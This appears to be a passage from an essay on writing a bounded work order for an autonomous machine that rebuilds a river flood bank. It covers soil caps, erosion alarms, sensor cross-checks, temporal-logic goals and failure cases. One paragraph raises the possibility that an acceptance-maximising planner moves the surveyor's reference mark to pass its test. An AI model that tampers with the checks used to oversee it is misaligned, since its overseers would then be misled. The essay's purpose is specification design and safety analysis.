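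The gap also relaxes the order, because the crest may now drop to 2.90 m or slightly lower, just below the 2.91 m in the US freeboard example. If the council needs at least 3.00 m at all times, it has to raise the whole range by 10 cm, which takes about another 300 m³.

If the whole crest drops from 3.00 to 2.90 m, the bank has lost 296 m³. At 100 m³ a day, a repair takes three days if nothing else washes away. If the river removes *e* cubic metres a day, the repair takes 296/(100 − *e*) days. The table ignores the one-day wait for a second survey.

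| Daily loss | Time to fall from 3.00 to 2.90 m | Result of repair | Soil placed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m³ | 30 days | Finished in 3.3 days | 329 m³ |
| 40 m³ | 7.4 days | Finished in 4.9 days | 493 m³ |
| 100 m³ | 3 days | The bank stays at 2.90 m | 200 m³ before the alarm |
| 150 m³ | 2 days | The bank keeps sinking | 200 m³ before the alarm |

The alarm compares the soil placed with the volume gained between surveys. If the bank gains less than half of what the machine places on two days in a row, the machine calls the duty engineer. In temporal logic, the condition behind this is

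G((*h* < 2.9) → F<sub>[0,144]</sub>(*h* ≥ 3)),

which means that whenever the crest is below 2.9 m, it must be back at 3 m within six days. At a daily gain of less than 50 m³, a full repair would take longer than that.

After the alarm, the machine may keep placing 100 m³ a day for two more days, which gives people time to respond. If it stopped immediately and the river were removing 100 m³ a day, the crest would fall by another 7 cm. After the two days, the machine parks, having placed 400 m³ in total. Without the alarm, it could place 1,000 m³ in ten days and leave the bank no higher than when it started.

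Maintenance also needs an end date because the machine can't confirm success until the period is over. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) gives an unfinished task a range of possible scores, since part of the signal is still in the future. Once the bank has reached 3.05 m, the score for "eventually at least 3 m" can't fall below 0.05, so the machine can report success at once. The score for "always at least 2.9 m" can still fall at any time before the period ends.

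### If the plan fails

Every evening, the machine estimates whether it can still finish with the time and soil left. If it can't, it reports this immediately and spreads the remaining soil evenly along the whole bank instead of finishing one stretch. With only 2,000 m³ in the yard, for example, the bank can reach 2.79 m. The machine then parks, and the council decides whether to find more soil or send a crew with sandbags.

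The machine can roughly check the receiver by estimating the bank's height from the amount of soil placed. If this estimate differs from the receiver's reading by more than 10 cm, the machine stops and requests a survey. If the receiver stuck at 2.90 m, the machine would then stop at a true height of about 3.00 m instead of continuing to the soil cap. A sudden loss of soil would also trigger the check. The machine can't tell from the two heights whether the receiver is broken or the bank has eroded, so a person has to look.

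If the forecast peak rises to 3.4 m, the machine keeps its original target and calls the council. Matching the new peak with no margin would take another 1,113 m³ and almost six days. The base would also be 16.6 m wide, which is wider than the mapped strip allows. A freeboard of 0.91 m above the peak would take 4,465 m³ and 22 days. With the flood due in two days, the council should probably spend its time on evacuation or temporary barriers.

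The town may flood while an official completes the paperwork. The council can reduce this risk by approving a second order in advance, which an official can then activate. That order would set a target of 3.4 m, allocate its own soil and include the neighbour's permission. The machine would still work toward a fixed height.

### Does the order prevent overrun?

The simplest cause of overrun was the lack of a completion test, and clause 5 supplies one. Several clauses deal with a test that never passes. The soil count detects a stuck sensor, the repair alarm detects rapid erosion, and the target stays fixed when the forecast changes. If all of these fail, the soil caps and time limits still end the work.

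The remaining cause was a goal that rewards more certainty after the test has passed. Under this order, the surveyor's acceptance ends the building phase, and the machine can be practically certain that it has received that acceptance. Extra soil also conflicts with clause 2. But a planner that maximises its chance of acceptance might benefit from moving the surveyor's reference mark. Clause 3 prohibits this but can't physically prevent it. Writing "use as little soil as possible" also doesn't guarantee that a trained system has that goal.

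The order also misses some errors that its measurements share. Suppose the receiver and the surveyor's level both use a reference that makes heights read 20 cm too high. The machine then stops at a true height of 2.85 m, and the surveyor accepts the bank. The soil count would differ from the receiver by only about 5 cm, too little to trigger the check. An error in the other direction would make the machine build too high, but only until it reached the soil cap.

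The order also allows damage inside the permitted strip. The machine can follow every clause and still crush a buried cable that nobody marked on the map. And a survey of the crest doesn't detect water seeping under the bank.

Slow erosion can also make the machine use a lot of soil without breaking any limit. If erosion removes 40 m³ a day, the machine makes two repairs during a 30-day warning and places 986 m³, which is just under the cap and does not trigger the alarm. If the council keeps renewing the order, the machine will need about 14,600 m³ a year to replace the lost soil, nearly three times the amount in the finished bank.
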